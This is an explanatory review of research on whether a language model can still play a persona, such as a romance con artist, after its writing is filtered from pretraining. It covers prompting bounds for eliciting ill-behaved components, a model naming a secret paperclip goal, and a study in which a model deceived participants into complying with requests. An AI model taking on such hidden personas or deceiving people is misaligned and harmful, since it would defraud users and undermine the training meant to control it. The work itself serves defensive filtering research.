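# Can a Language Model Play a Persona Deleted from Its Training Data? Evidence from Prompts, Examples and Brief Fine-Tuning

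## What deleting and reconstructing a persona mean

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers build one in stages, the longest of which is pretraining. During pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the words that actually come next in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The result is a base model. Further training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests.

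Predicting text well depends on having some idea of who is writing it. A quarrel on a web forum and a speech by Barack Obama continue differently even if they open on the same subject. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that next-word prediction therefore leads a model to infer properties of the text's likely author, and that these inferences shape what the model writes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example in which a base model made by the AI company Anthropic completes a story. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. In the model's completion, David protects his own ambitions and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

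*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) treats a base model as a mixture of personas. If a prompt contains little about its author, many different authors could have written it, and the model may continue as a different one on each run. More context reduces the number of plausible authors, a process some theorists describe in Bayesian terms.

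### Why remove an author

A developer may not want a model to be able to continue every author's writing, such as a con artist's. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals spend weeks building an emotional bond by text message before steering the victim towards a fake investment. In a week-long experiment, 22 participants each chatted with a human operator and a language model, believing both to be people. They complied with 46% of the model's requests and 18% of the human operator's. The sample is small, but a model that plays this part well would be useful to criminals.

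Hostile AIs are another candidate for removal. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a reply for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic assistant, and stopped partway through a sentence about a secret goal. The model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips, a common goal of runaway AIs in stories. The researchers think the model drew on AI characters in its pretraining text, and find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's later training produced that goal.

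Developers usually deal with unwanted personas by training the finished model to behave well. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, point out that this makes a helpful assistant the default but leaves the alternatives in the weights, so a prompt can still bring them out. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that removing a capability from a base model is extremely hard. These limits motivate filtering, which means removing chosen documents before pretraining starts. Removing an entire kind of author would go much further than the filtering developers already do for other purposes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated removal of sexual material and personal data, and leaves detection of individual harms to future filtering.

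### The con artist's letters

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can be formal at work and casual with friends and still have one persona. The term also covers a consistent type of author, such as the con artist, as long as a model can continue that type's way of writing and acting.

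Suppose a developer removes from the pretraining data every letter that a con artist wrote to a victim, but keeps police reports, victims' accounts and novels about fraud. The con artist is then a deleted persona. The model is never trained to continue a con artist's letter, but it is trained on a lot of text about con artists.

Philosophers of language distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A swindler who writes "I need the money by Friday" uses the sentence, while a detective who copies it into a report mentions it. The two kinds of writing also carry different information, and writing about a persona sometimes carries more. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* argues that many scam emails tell absurd tales of West African riches because the absurdity drives away everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer wastes no time on people who will never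 pay. A scam email that included this reasoning would not work. A model could learn the strange story from the emails, but it would learn the reason for it much more easily from Herley's paper.

A developer who removes whole letters but leaves the quotations from them in police reports may delete less than intended, because models can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, trained on English documents with occasional snippets of French, and that researchers could then prompt it to produce basic French. Automatic filters also remove some text they should keep and miss some they should remove. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how classifiers can misclassify text as harmful when it quotes harmful language in order to oppose it. A filter like that might discard the police reports. The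 three commercial and open safety filters that Gressel and colleagues tried caught none of the romance-baiting conversations, because a friendly chat looks harmless.

Some experiments also deliberately remove writing about a persona. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out general discussion of AI as well as unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This is closer to deleting writing both by and about a persona than to deleting only the persona's own words, and a model's behaviour after one kind of deletion may not predict its behaviour after the other.

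It also matters whether the developer deletes one author or a whole kind of author. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) formally distinguishes an individual agent, which has its own beliefs and style, from a persona, which is the source of a group of similar agents. If the developer removes one swindler's letters and keeps those of a thousand others, the model lacks his pet phrases and invented biography but has still seen how swindlers write. Imitating him is therefore an easier test than imitating a swindler after all such letters have been removed. But a criminal can use any competent swindler, so more imitations would serve his purpose than would serve someone trying to impersonate a specific person.

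### Manner, motive, facts and skill

Playing the con artist fully takes manner, motive, facts and skill, and deletion may affect some of these more than others. The manner is the tone of the letters, which are warm and flattering, then suddenly urgent. The motive is to get money while appearing to want affection. The facts include how a fraudulent investment site works and what someone posing as an oil-rig engineer would need to know. The skill is in using all of this on one person over weeks, by remembering what she said about her sister, calming her doubts and choosing when to ask for money.

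Police reports contain the con artist's motive and many of the facts. Novels may supply some of the manner, and so do the genuine love letters and sales letters still in the training data. Skill seems the hardest to learn from secondhand sources. One trafficked worker whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed described extensive training in addition to ready-made scripts. But much of the skill is ordinary warmth used to deceive, and Gressel and colleagues note that models learn the language of empathy and rapport from fiction, dialogues and supportive exchanges. These sources remain in the training data after the con artist is deleted.

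Tests can mislead if they don't measure these components separately. A model might imitate a con artist's tone convincingly but never ask for money, and a grader who looked only at tone would record a success. A model may also be able to explain how con artists operate without being able to act as one. Under Li and colleagues' definition, a model has forgotten a persona if instructions no longer get it to respond in that way, even if it can still describe the persona.

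### Three routes back

Reconstruction means getting a model to play a deleted persona. The easiest way is to describe the persona in the prompt, for instance by asking for the letters of a swindler who poses as a widowed engineer abroad. A description can state the motive and a few facts, but the model has to provide everything else. Kang and colleagues stress that a short list of traits fits a vast number of different people, so two runs from the same list can produce characters that contradict each other. They report that a long life story specifies the character better.

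Alternatively, the prompt can contain samples of the persona's own writing, from a handful of letters (few-shot prompting) to hundreds (many-shot prompting). Models can learn a task or a manner from a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning, but the effect lasts only while the samples are in the prompt. Marks and colleagues cite earlier work in which fourteen sample conversations were enough to make a base model act as a rudimentary assistant. Kang and colleagues found that short samples of a particular person's dialogue can get a base model to imitate that person. Sample letters show the persona's manner directly, but the model has to infer the motive, because a good scam letter conceals it.

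Brief fine-tuning, the remaining route, is further training on a small dataset. It changes the weights, so the new behaviour persists without any special prompt. Marks and colleagues suggest predicting its effect by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the dataset, then expecting the model to become more like that character. The dataset can describe the persona instead of quoting it. In an experiment they discuss, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its fine-tuning data contained no demonstrations of this. But the model already knew German, so the training only had to connect a name to an existing ability, and reproducing the con artist's letters might require more.

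It matters that the fine-tuning is brief, because with enough letters and training it amounts to the pretraining that the developer left out and could bring back any persona. Whether a persona is recoverable is therefore mostly a question of how much data and training it takes to recover it.

### How to measure reconstruction

The cleanest measurement compares the filtered model with an unfiltered twin, which has the same design and training procedure but is trained on the full data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) call a filtered model's performance recovered when it matches the unfiltered model's on the measure in question. Their models predict protein sequences instead of prose, but the definition also applies to language models. They tested the filtered models at intervals during fine-tuning,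 so they report the cost of recovery as a range. Their most expensive case took between 12 and 20 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and cost about 47 to 79 dollars. Rathi and Radford similarly measure how much fine-tuning a filtered language model needs to match its twin.

The twin also needs some prompting to play a persona, since a base model does not write scam letters unless something in the context calls for them. The sensible comparison is therefore between how much help each model needs. If the twin needed two sample letters to write convincingly and the filtered model needed twenty, the effect of deletion would be eighteen extra letters. An experimenter can make the same comparison by counting prompt tokens (the word fragments that models process) or training steps.

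Letters in a prompt and steps of fine-tuning are awkward to compare with each other. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a common unit. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a target score δ when it has access to the model:

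C(T at δ | θ) = the smallest len(P) such that score(P with θ) ≥ δ

The program P can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights, so all three ways of restoring a persona can be measured by length. For the con artist, the effect of deletion would be C for the filtered model minus C for its twin. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so any measured length is only an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a program of about 151 kilobytes could be enough for an ordinary model to perform well on some tasks. They did not test models with a persona missing.

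If the developer only deletes documents, the filtered model trains on less text than its twin, and a difference between them might reflect the amount of text rather than its content. Tice and colleagues replaced the deleted text by repeating documents from what remained. Minder and colleagues left harmful documents in their filtered model's training stream but switched off learning on every word of them, so both models processed identical batches.

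All this takes a lot of compute, roughly 20,000 hours of H100 time for each model in the study by Tice and colleagues. Using an ordinary model that already exists would avoid this, but its success would have two possible explanations. Suppose it writes an excellent scam letter after reading a one-paragraph description of a con artist. The letter would look the same whether the model built the persona from the description or the description merely pointed it to thousands of real scam letters in its training data.

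Suppressing the persona after training does not avoid this problem. Li and colleagues tried standard removal methods on a model's impolite persona. One method made the model much worse at reproducing its earlier rude answers, but their score for how much of the rudeness itself had been removed rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. A persona that reappears after such treatment may never have been removed. Failure in an ordinary model is more informative, because if a base model trained on the letters cannot play the con artist from a description, a similar model that was not trained on them probably cannot either.

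### Two expectations

One view is that a model cannot imitate an author it never read. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the text in its corpus, so if the corpus has no con artists' letters, training never rewards the model for predicting one. *Position* (2026), a paper about how censors could exploit alignment methods, states that a model cannot generate information absent from pretraining without explicit later training or added context. Those exceptions are the three routes back, but someone who holds this view can reply that the routes are limited. A letter involves hundreds of small choices that no police report records, and reading concert reviews does not teach a person to play the violin. On this view, the filtered model should lag far behind its twin until it has seen many real letters.

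The opposing view is that a model can assemble the persona from parts. Minder and colleagues describe a common hypothesis that the AI assistant is itself assembled from fragments of many speakers' personas rather than inherited from any single one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues more generally that what people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a capable model has to predict the world around an author as well as simulate individual authors. A model that has learned about loneliness, greed, banks and lies might then infer what a swindler would write, much as a novelist does. If so, a good description should bring the filtered model close to its twin, and a few letters should remove most of the remaining difference.

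Marks and colleagues report some evidence that personas have parts. Inside one model, researchers could break down a direction associated with "evil" into smaller features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. But that model was trained on ordinary data, which includes villains, so the finding does not show whether the parts would combine in a model trained on data without the whole persona.

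Both views could be right about different parts of a persona. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect that filtering works much better against precise knowledge than against propensities such as toxicity, which need no special facts. The con artist persona includes both. A one-paragraph description might bring back the flattery, but the details of how the fake investment site works might stay missing until someone supplied them.

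## What theory says about authors a model never saw

The two expectations correspond to two ways a model might store the authors it has read. It might store them as a list of complete authors, from which the prompt selects, or as traits that it can recombine. Theorists have analyzed both possibilities, and experimenters have tested them on small networks trained on artificial data, where they control exactly what is missing from the training data.

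### Choosing among known authors

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to explain in-context learning as a choice among things the model already knows, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In this theory, a hidden "concept" generates each pretraining document. A short biography, for instance, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. If a prompt pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", the biography concept explains the pairs best, so the model predicts "Polish" after Marie Curie's name.

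The same mathematics applies if the concepts are kinds of author. The model's prediction is then a sum over authors, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

P(next word | prompt) = sum over authors of P(next word | author, prompt) × P(author | prompt)

Bayes' rule supplies the weights. An author's probability given the prompt is proportional to its prior weight, meaning its share of the training data, times the probability that this author would have written the prompt:

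P(author | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | author) × P(author)

Suppose con artists wrote one in a million training documents, and a con artist is ten times as likely as anyone else to write each sample letter in the prompt. The odds that a con artist wrote the prompt start at about one to a million, and each letter multiplies them by ten.

| Sample letters in the prompt | Prior weight one in a million | Prior weight one in a billion | Prior weight zero |
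|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 5 | 9% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 6 | 50% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 7 | 91% | 1% | 0% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 50% | 0% |

If the con artist were a thousand times rarer, the model would need only three more letters, because the number of letters needed grows with the logarithm of the rarity. Rarity therefore gives little protection. But if the con artist's weight is zero, no number of letters can raise it, because each letter only multiplies the weight by ten.

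When a learner of this kind reads letters from an author with zero weight, it shifts weight to the remaining authors who best explain the letters, perhaps a sincere suitor who is short of money or a novelist writing in a swindler's voice. If the novelist's imitation is good, the learner may continue the letters quite well without having a con artist on its list. The practical effect of a zero weight therefore depends on which other authors remain.

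Xie and colleagues prove that a model's predictions become as good as possible as examples accumulate, provided the examples distinguish the right concept from the others clearly enough. They assume that the concept behind the prompt belongs to the family of concepts in the training data, and that every member of the family has some prior weight, so their proof does not cover deleted authors.

They ran one experiment outside these assumptions. They generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and trained small networks on it. When prompts came from the five trained concepts, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When prompts came from five new random concepts, a four-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) failed to learn from the examples. This is fairly weak evidence that deletion works. A transformer of that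 size reached only about 60% accuracy on the trained concepts even with 64 long examples, and training on just five concepts gives a network little pressure to learn anything more general.

Real language models also probably do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites research on both sides, including evidence that they violate the martingale property. This property requires a Bayesian's current forecast to equal the average of the forecasts it would make after one more observation. Otherwise, it could predict which way its forecast would move. If a model violates this property, a conclusion that follows exactly from Bayes' rule, such as "zero stays zero", may hold only approximately for the model.

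### The theorem that deletion tries to escape

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a similar mixture to show why it is hard to make a behaviour unreachable by making it rare. They divide everything a model might write into an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness.

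The theorem assumes that α is greater than zero. It also assumes that text from P₋ stays distinguishable from text by P₊: however much has come before, each further sentence drawn from P₋ must favour P₋ by at least β on average, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Finally, the average score of P₋ must stay at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. Under these conditions, for any small ε, there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

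(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The logarithm of 1/α is the same one as in the con artist table. There, each letter provides tenfold evidence, so β is 2.3, and the weight α is one in a million, so log(1/α) is 13.8. Dividing 13.8 by 2.3 gives six letters.

For the Llama family of models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. At the low end of both ranges, the weight α is about one in 66 million. With ε set to 0.1, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough. If log(1/α) is 30 and β is still 5, the weight is about one in ten trillion, and seven sentences are enough.

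These estimates use a stand-in for the ill-behaved component, because nobody knows how to extract the true one from a model. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a chat model to behave badly and treated the copy as P₋. Prompts sampled from the copy made the original model behave badly after roughly the three sentences that their fitted values predicted. They also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the base model, which suggests that training against a behaviour may make it rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

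Other defences that leave α above zero only lengthen the prompt needed to overcome them. A fixed instruction to behave well adds an amount roughly proportional to its own length, and choosing the best of n answers adds log(n)/β sentences.

Deleting training data could violate the theorem's assumption that α is greater than zero. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the components could correspond to the sources of the training text. If a developer removes every source that belongs to P₋, then α is zero, log(1/α) is infinite, and the theorem no longer guarantees that a prompt exists, though one still might. The theorem also concerns behaviour rather than particular authors, so if the developer removes writing by con artists but keeps writing by blackmailers, the weight of dishonest writing in general is still above zero.

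Having weight above zero is a strict condition, because the mixture formula then implies that P(text) is at least α × P₋(text) for every text, however long. A model that gives con artists a weight of one in a million can therefore lose at most about 20 bits in total against a perfect predictor of con artists, even over years of letters. If a model instead predicts every letter slightly worse than the perfect predictor and never improves, its losses grow without limit, so in this strict sense the con artist has zero weight in it. A victim might still find nothing wrong with one of its letters, because zero weight rules out only a perfect imitation.

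### Whole types or separate traits

Xie and colleagues suggested that a model might get beyond the concepts in its training data if it learned meaning and syntax separately, because it might then handle new pairings of the two. The same idea applies to the traits of authors.

In a simplified example, authors differ only in whether they are affectionate, whether they are deceitful, and whether they ask for money, and the eight resulting types are equally common. A student writing home for rent money is affectionate and honest. Someone who sends fake invoices is deceitful and asks for money but shows no affection. Romance con artists have all three traits and make up 12.5% of authors.

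Now delete the con artist. A learner that stores whole types has seen seven of them, gives each a probability of one seventh, and gives the con artist zero. A learner that stores traits separately does something else. Each trait belonged to four of the original types, one of which was the con artist, so each trait appears in three of the seven that remain. If the learner treats the traits as independent, it gives the con artist a probability of

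(3/7) × (3/7) × (3/7) = 27/343 ≈ 7.9%

So the deletion reduces the con artist's probability from 12.5% to 7.9%. If each sample letter multiplies the odds of the con artist by ten, about a fifth of one letter's evidence makes up the difference. With ten traits instead of three, deleting the one type that has all ten leaves it with 99% of its original probability.

A description in the prompt also affects the two learners differently. Suppose it states all three traits and multiplies the odds on each by ten. For the learner that stores traits, the con artist's probability rises from 7.9% to about 69%, compared with 75% without the deletion. For the learner that stores whole types, the con artist's probability stays at zero, and 91% of the probability goes to the three types that have two of the traits, so it might write as an affectionate liar who never mentions money.

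In this example, the result depends heavily on how broadly the developer deletes. For the learner that stores traits, removing every author who is both affectionate and deceitful lowers the con artist to 5.6%. Removing every deceitful author lowers it to zero, because the learner then has no deceit to combine with other traits. But the broader deletion would also remove the invoice forgers, the unfaithful spouses and much else that a useful model ought to understand.

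All these numbers depend on the traits being independent, which they may not be. If nearly all affectionate authors are honest, for example, multiplying the traits' separate frequencies gives the wrong answer even before any deletion. A trait may occur only in the deleted type, in which case its frequency after deletion is zero. One trait may also change how another is expressed. A con artist's affectionate letters include reasons never to meet in person, and he may ask for money by seeming reluctant to accept any, so combining a love letter with a begging letter would not reproduce his writing.

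Deletion also breaks independence, since the three traits now never occur together. A learner that treats them as independent assigns 7.9% of its probability to a type that does not occur, so it predicts the remaining types worse than it could, by about 0.15 bits per author. Training would tend to correct this error, but only weakly, because 0.15 bits is small compared with all the other information in a letter.

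In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether small transformers track several hidden processes jointly or separately. They ran five processes side by side and combined their outputs at each step into one of 432 arbitrary symbols, so that nothing in a symbol revealed that it had parts. A network could track the full combination of hidden states, which takes 242 dimensions of its internal activity, or track the five processes separately, which takes 10. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained networks' activity, compared with the 135 that tracking the full combination would have needed.

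Separate storage loses nothing as long as the processes are independent given the symbols observed so far. Shai and colleagues broke this condition by replacing some symbols with random ones. The networks still settled on the ten-dimensional form within a few hundred training steps, even though this form made their predictions worse. With heavier noise, they gradually added dimensions as training continued. So small networks learn the parts first and the exceptions later, if ignoring the exceptions hurts prediction enough. That makes the trait-based learner more plausible, as do the smaller features inside the "evil" direction that Marks and colleagues describe. Shai and colleagues measured how networks store combinations, but they did not delete any from the training data, so they did not test what networks do with a missing one.

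### Small transformers on tasks they never saw

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether a prior probability of zero stays zero when a model sees examples in its prompt. Each example consists of eight numbers and an answer, which is a weighted sum of the eight plus some noise. The hidden weights define the task. The transformer sees up to 16 examples and predicts the answers. Pretraining used a fixed set of tasks, so each task in the set corresponds to an author with some prior probability, and any task outside it corresponds to an author with none.

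They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One was a Bayesian predictor that assumed every task came from the pretraining set. The other was ridge regression, a standard statistical method that is optimal here if the task could be any of infinitely many. With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer matched the Bayesian predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions diverged from the Bayesian ones, and past a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression.

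Below the threshold, training on more examples of each task made the transformer more like the Bayesian with its fixed list. Above it, more examples made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though the fixed list would have predicted the training data better. So the transformer solved tasks with zero weight because it did not fit its training data perfectly. The failure that Xie and colleagues found with five concepts is consistent with this, although the two experiments use different kinds of data and the threshold may not apply to both.

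Raventós and colleagues drew the new tasks from the same bell-shaped distribution as the old ones, which is like removing some swindlers at random and leaving others of every sort. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, came closer to deleting a whole kind of author. They treated each task as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained only on directions within a chosen angle of a fixed axis. A Bayesian learner whose prior covers only those directions can never conclude that the true task lies outside them, and at best picks the nearest task inside.

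When the training region extended less than about 120 degrees from the axis, the transformers did well only inside it, though they showed some ability outside it once the region reached 45 degrees. When the region extended further than about 120 degrees, they did equally well in every direction, including directly opposite the axis. The threshold rose to about 135 degrees when the examples contained noise.

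In ten dimensions, the region within an angle of 120 degrees contains about 94% of all directions, so the transformers filled a gap of about 6%. In three dimensions, where Goddard and colleagues found nearly the same threshold, the gap is a quarter of all directions. This is discouraging for someone who wants to delete a persona, because filtering usually removes a small part of a very broad collection of text, and these transformers filled gaps when their training was broad.

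Goddard and colleagues, however, cite an experiment by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed. The test tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks, so they had no component in common with anything in training. The opposite of a familiar task is easier because it has the same components with the signs reversed.

The main evidence that transformers are limited to what they were trained on comes from Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on a mixture of families of functions, such as straight lines and sine waves. Given examples from a trained family, it identified the family and predicted almost as well as a model trained on that family alone. Given examples from the sum of a line and a sine wave, it predicted well when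 one of the two dominated but erratically when both contributed substantially.

They also tried sine waves with frequencies far from the usual range. Roughly 100 of the billion training examples had frequencies outside the range from 0.01 to 5. The transformer handled fairly rare frequencies but failed on the most extreme ones. This differs from the con artist table, where any weight above zero is eventually enough. A real network may fail to learn an author who appears in one document in ten million.

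The line-plus-sine result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that a model could build a con artist from a lover and a salesman. The training data contained no sums of different families, so the transformer's training did not reward learning to add them. Ordinary text is full of authors who combine traits, so a model trained on it gets a lot of practice at combining them, even if one particular combination is missing.

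### Missing combinations and missing parts

*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that closely resembles the three-trait example. Each task has three secret positions in a string of ten binary digits. The transformer sees strings with their answers and has to work out whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even. The answers in the prompt include the running result after each secret position, so the transformer can handle the positions one at a time.

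In one version, the researchers removed every training task that used both position 4 and position 6. The training data still included each position paired with others, and the transformer solved the removed tasks with 96.2% accuracy. In another version, they removed every task with position 5 in second place. Position 5 still appeared in other places, but accuracy on the removed tasks was 45.6%, about the same as guessing.

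In the con artist's case, the missing pair is like affection and deceit that never occur in the same author. The missing position is like a skill that appears in the training data only in another role. A model might be trained on many accounts of how a swindler calms a victim's doubts without ever having to predict what the swindler says next. If language models have the same weakness, knowledge from police reports may not transfer easily to writing the con artist's letters. The comparison is loose, though, because a position in a sequence of three is much more rigid than a role in a conversation.

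Combination can also require very few training tasks. With strings of 15 digits and seven secret positions, training on about 122 tasks was enough for more than 95% accuracy on some 6,400 others. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that if a task consists of T steps with D options at each step, a suitable learner can in principle cover all D^T tasks after training on only about D × log(D) of them, up to a small correction for T. The proof assumes that the training tasks are a random sample of all tasks, and a developer who deletes a persona makes the sample non-random.

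When the transformers had to give the final answer without intermediate results, they stayed close to guessing on new tasks, no matter how many tasks they had trained on. Language models write letters one word at a time, so each sentence can build on the last. But the intermediate steps in a letter are not labeled, and a con artist's plan may never appear in the letter's text.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that many of the field's positive results for models it calls direct may be artifacts of benchmark design. A test of a new combination shows little if the training data contained something equivalent. The same problem would affect a test of the con artist if the filter had not removed charity scammers who write nearly identical letters.

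### From number puzzles to letters

It is hard to say how much of this applies to language because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to divide a pretraining corpus into tasks or measure its diversity. If each author counted as a task, every large language model would be well past the threshold they found, since its corpus contains far more than 32,768 authors. But a million cheerful product reviews might add very little diversity. Raventós and colleagues still think a moderate threshold may mean that models can solve many language tasks quite unlike their training text.

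Yadlowsky and colleagues are more cautious. They tried to repeat their experiment with numbers converted into tokens, as in a language model, but the network did not learn the training data properly. They add that in natural language it is less clear what counts as a family of tasks or a blend of two families.

Of these experiments, a translation task by Abedsoltan and colleagues is the closest to ordinary language. A transformer had to infer a chain of languages from examples and translate a word along it, for instance from "butterfly" to "papillon" to "schmetterling". Training on a few hundred chains was enough for it to generalize to about a million. Longer chains needed more training tasks than the theory predicted, possibly because errors accumulated from step to step.

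Increasing model size could help or hinder generalisation to unseen authors. Shai and colleagues expect larger models to be under even more pressure to store the world in parts, because the number of possible combinations far exceeds the dimensions available. They argue for this but did not measure it, since their main networks had four layers and read sequences of eight symbols. However, Raventós and colleagues found that increasing the capacity of their smallest transformers raised the number of tasks needed for generalisation, which is consistent with bigger networks being able to memorise more tasks.

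Regression is also easier than letter writing because 16 examples almost determine the eight unknown weights, so the network only needs a general method for finding them. A few scam letters don't determine most of a con artist's choices, and no general method can recover the rest. The filtered model has to infer those choices from other authors, and whether the result is convincing depends on how similar those authors are to the con artist.

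These considerations suggest that a filtered model should nearly match its unfiltered twin where other authors display the con artist's traits in the same role, as with flattery or urgency, but lag where a trait appears only in descriptions or only in the deleted letters. The small-transformer experiments support this for samples in a prompt. They do not test descriptions, because none of these networks could process them.

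## Imitating people, languages and eras missing from the training data

Unlike those small networks, large language models can use descriptions as well as samples. Researchers have tested them on targets that were absent from the training data because they were private, obscure or too recent, including ordinary Americans, a newly documented language and computer programming. These targets are all harmless, but the tests give an idea of how much a prompt can make up for missing training data.

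The tests differ in whether the training data lacked only a particular individual or a whole category. A model asked to answer as a particular retired nurse in Ohio has never read about her, but it has read a lot by and about people like her. A model whose newest text dates from 1930 has never read a computer program, so it is more like a model with a deleted persona.

### Answering as a private individual

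For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire on politics, religion and family), took a personality test and played economic games for real money. The researchers then put information about one participant at a time into a prompt and told a model to answer as that person. They kept the answers they were testing out of the prompt and dropped survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model.

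| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given a paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Model given demographics (age, race, politics and so on) | 60.4% |
| Model given other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
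| The participant, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

Of these, the paragraph is the closest to what a user would write to describe a character, and it did no better than giving everyone the most common answer. But the full interview was not necessary. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving about 1,300 words, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bulleted summary, which dropped the participant's own phrasing, gave 68.7%. So most of the benefit came from facts about the person's life and views, which a description could supply as well as the person's own words.

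The model still had to interpret those facts. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a model trained on text about many other students can infer that a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. The same remark would be much less useful to a model trained on no text by or about students.

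Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, which raised its accuracy on new participants from 69.0% to 75.2%. Given only demographics, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2%, so it still needed details about the individual.

The interviews did not help the model predict choices in the economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The model's choices were closer to those that earned the most money than real people's were. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express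 without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test and found weaker agreement. Each "digital twin" was a model prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters in all. The researchers ran 19 new studies on the real people and their twins, with 164 outcomes ranging from willingness to share a news article to interest in a job. They scored each answer by its distance from the real one, so a twin that was one step off on a seven-point scale scored 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for prompts with only demographics, 0.734 for prompts with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers.

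The extra information helped the twins reflect differences between people. Across participants, the correlation between a twin's answer and its human's was 0.20 on average, compared with 0.15 for demographics and 0.08 for the empty prompt. But 0.20 is still low, so if Ann is more willing than Bob to share an article, their twins will often show the reverse.

These results conflict less than they appear to. An earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues reported that interviews achieved 85% of participants' own consistency, but in the current version, giving everyone the most common answer would achieve about 75% by the same calculation. Park and colleagues also found one of the faults that Peng and colleagues describe. With demographics alone, the model's answers matched those of a generic simulation 75% of the time and those of the actual person 61%. With the interview and survey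 together, the figures were 64% and 73%. The choice of questions probably matters as well. The General Social Survey asks about subjects that a two-hour life interview tends to cover, whereas many of the questions in the 19 studies were only distantly related to anything in the twins' prompts.

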